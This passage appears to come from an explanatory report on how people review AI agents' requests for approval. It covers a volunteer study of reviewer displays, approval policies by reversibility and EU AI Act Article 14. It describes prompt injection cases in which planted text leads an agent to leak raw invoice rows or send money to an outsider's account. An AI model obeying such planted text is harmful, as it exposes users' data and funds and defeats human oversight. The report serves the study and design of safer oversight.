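A person cannot judge some requests from what the prompt shows. In 31 of the 290 file incidents, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, runs whatever code that file contains.

In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Planted text makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are fine. The reviewer has to know where the file's contents came from to see the problem.

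Hossain and colleagues tested four displays on 80 volunteers, 20 per display. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The third and fourth displays contained the same facts, but the fourth combined the relevant events into a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
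| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, linked to the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the further gain from linking them could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers with either of the last two displays approved 7 of 30 harmful requests.

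Real reviewers may well do worse than the volunteers, who had good reason to be suspicious because half the requests they saw were harmful. Better displays may also lead reviewers to reject some harmless requests. If the bank's employees did so as often as the volunteers with the best display, they would refuse about 28 of the 199 honest transfers held each day.

The linked display also depends on software that traces where the data came from. In a separate test, that software detected 107 of 120 violations. If it misses one, the reviewer may get a reassuring summary of a harmful action. Hossain and colleagues therefore let reviewers open the events behind each statement, and their display marks where evidence is missing. They haven't yet tested whether people notice when a summary is wrong.

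For the $1,800 transfer, a useful display would include the customer's words ("pay my landlord"), the account that received his earlier rent payments and the source of the new account number. The employee could then see that the number came from a payment reference, which an outsider can write. If the display showed only an amount and two account numbers, even a careful employee would have little reason to refuse.

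### Asking only when it matters

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends choosing which actions a person should approve based on whether someone can undo the action and how much harm it would do if it were wrong. By that test, the bank's agent could edit internal notes without approval but would need approval to email a customer's statement.

Whether an action needs approval can depend as much on the setting as on the action itself. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) note in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that a robot's movement may be acceptable in simulation but need approval in a space it shares with people. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer uses a model judge to supervise all his coding, but switches to manual review when Claude comments on other people's code.

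For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an undo button afterwards. The bank could delay a transfer to a new recipient by an hour and notify the customer in its app. No employee has to review the transfer, and the decision goes to the customer, who knows best whether the payment is right. However, the transfer goes through if the customer doesn't respond, so the delay doesn't protect someone who is asleep. The bank could use delays for small amounts and keep employee approval for large ones.

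Yan also suggests turning repeated approvals into a narrower rule. If a customer keeps approving payments to the same landlord, the bank could offer to allow them automatically up to the usual rent. The customer should have to confirm the new rule, since agreeing to one payment isn't agreeing to all later ones. Anthropic's model judge sometimes failed to make this distinction.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

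The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the AI Act's rules on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

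The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, it takes effect on the same dates as Article 12, the earlier of which is 2 December 2027. Like Article 12, it would cover an agent that assessed loan applicants but probably not the support agent.

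*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments support this concern. A bank could warn its employees about automation bias and still give them a one-line prompt. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved more than half of the harmful requests when they saw that display.
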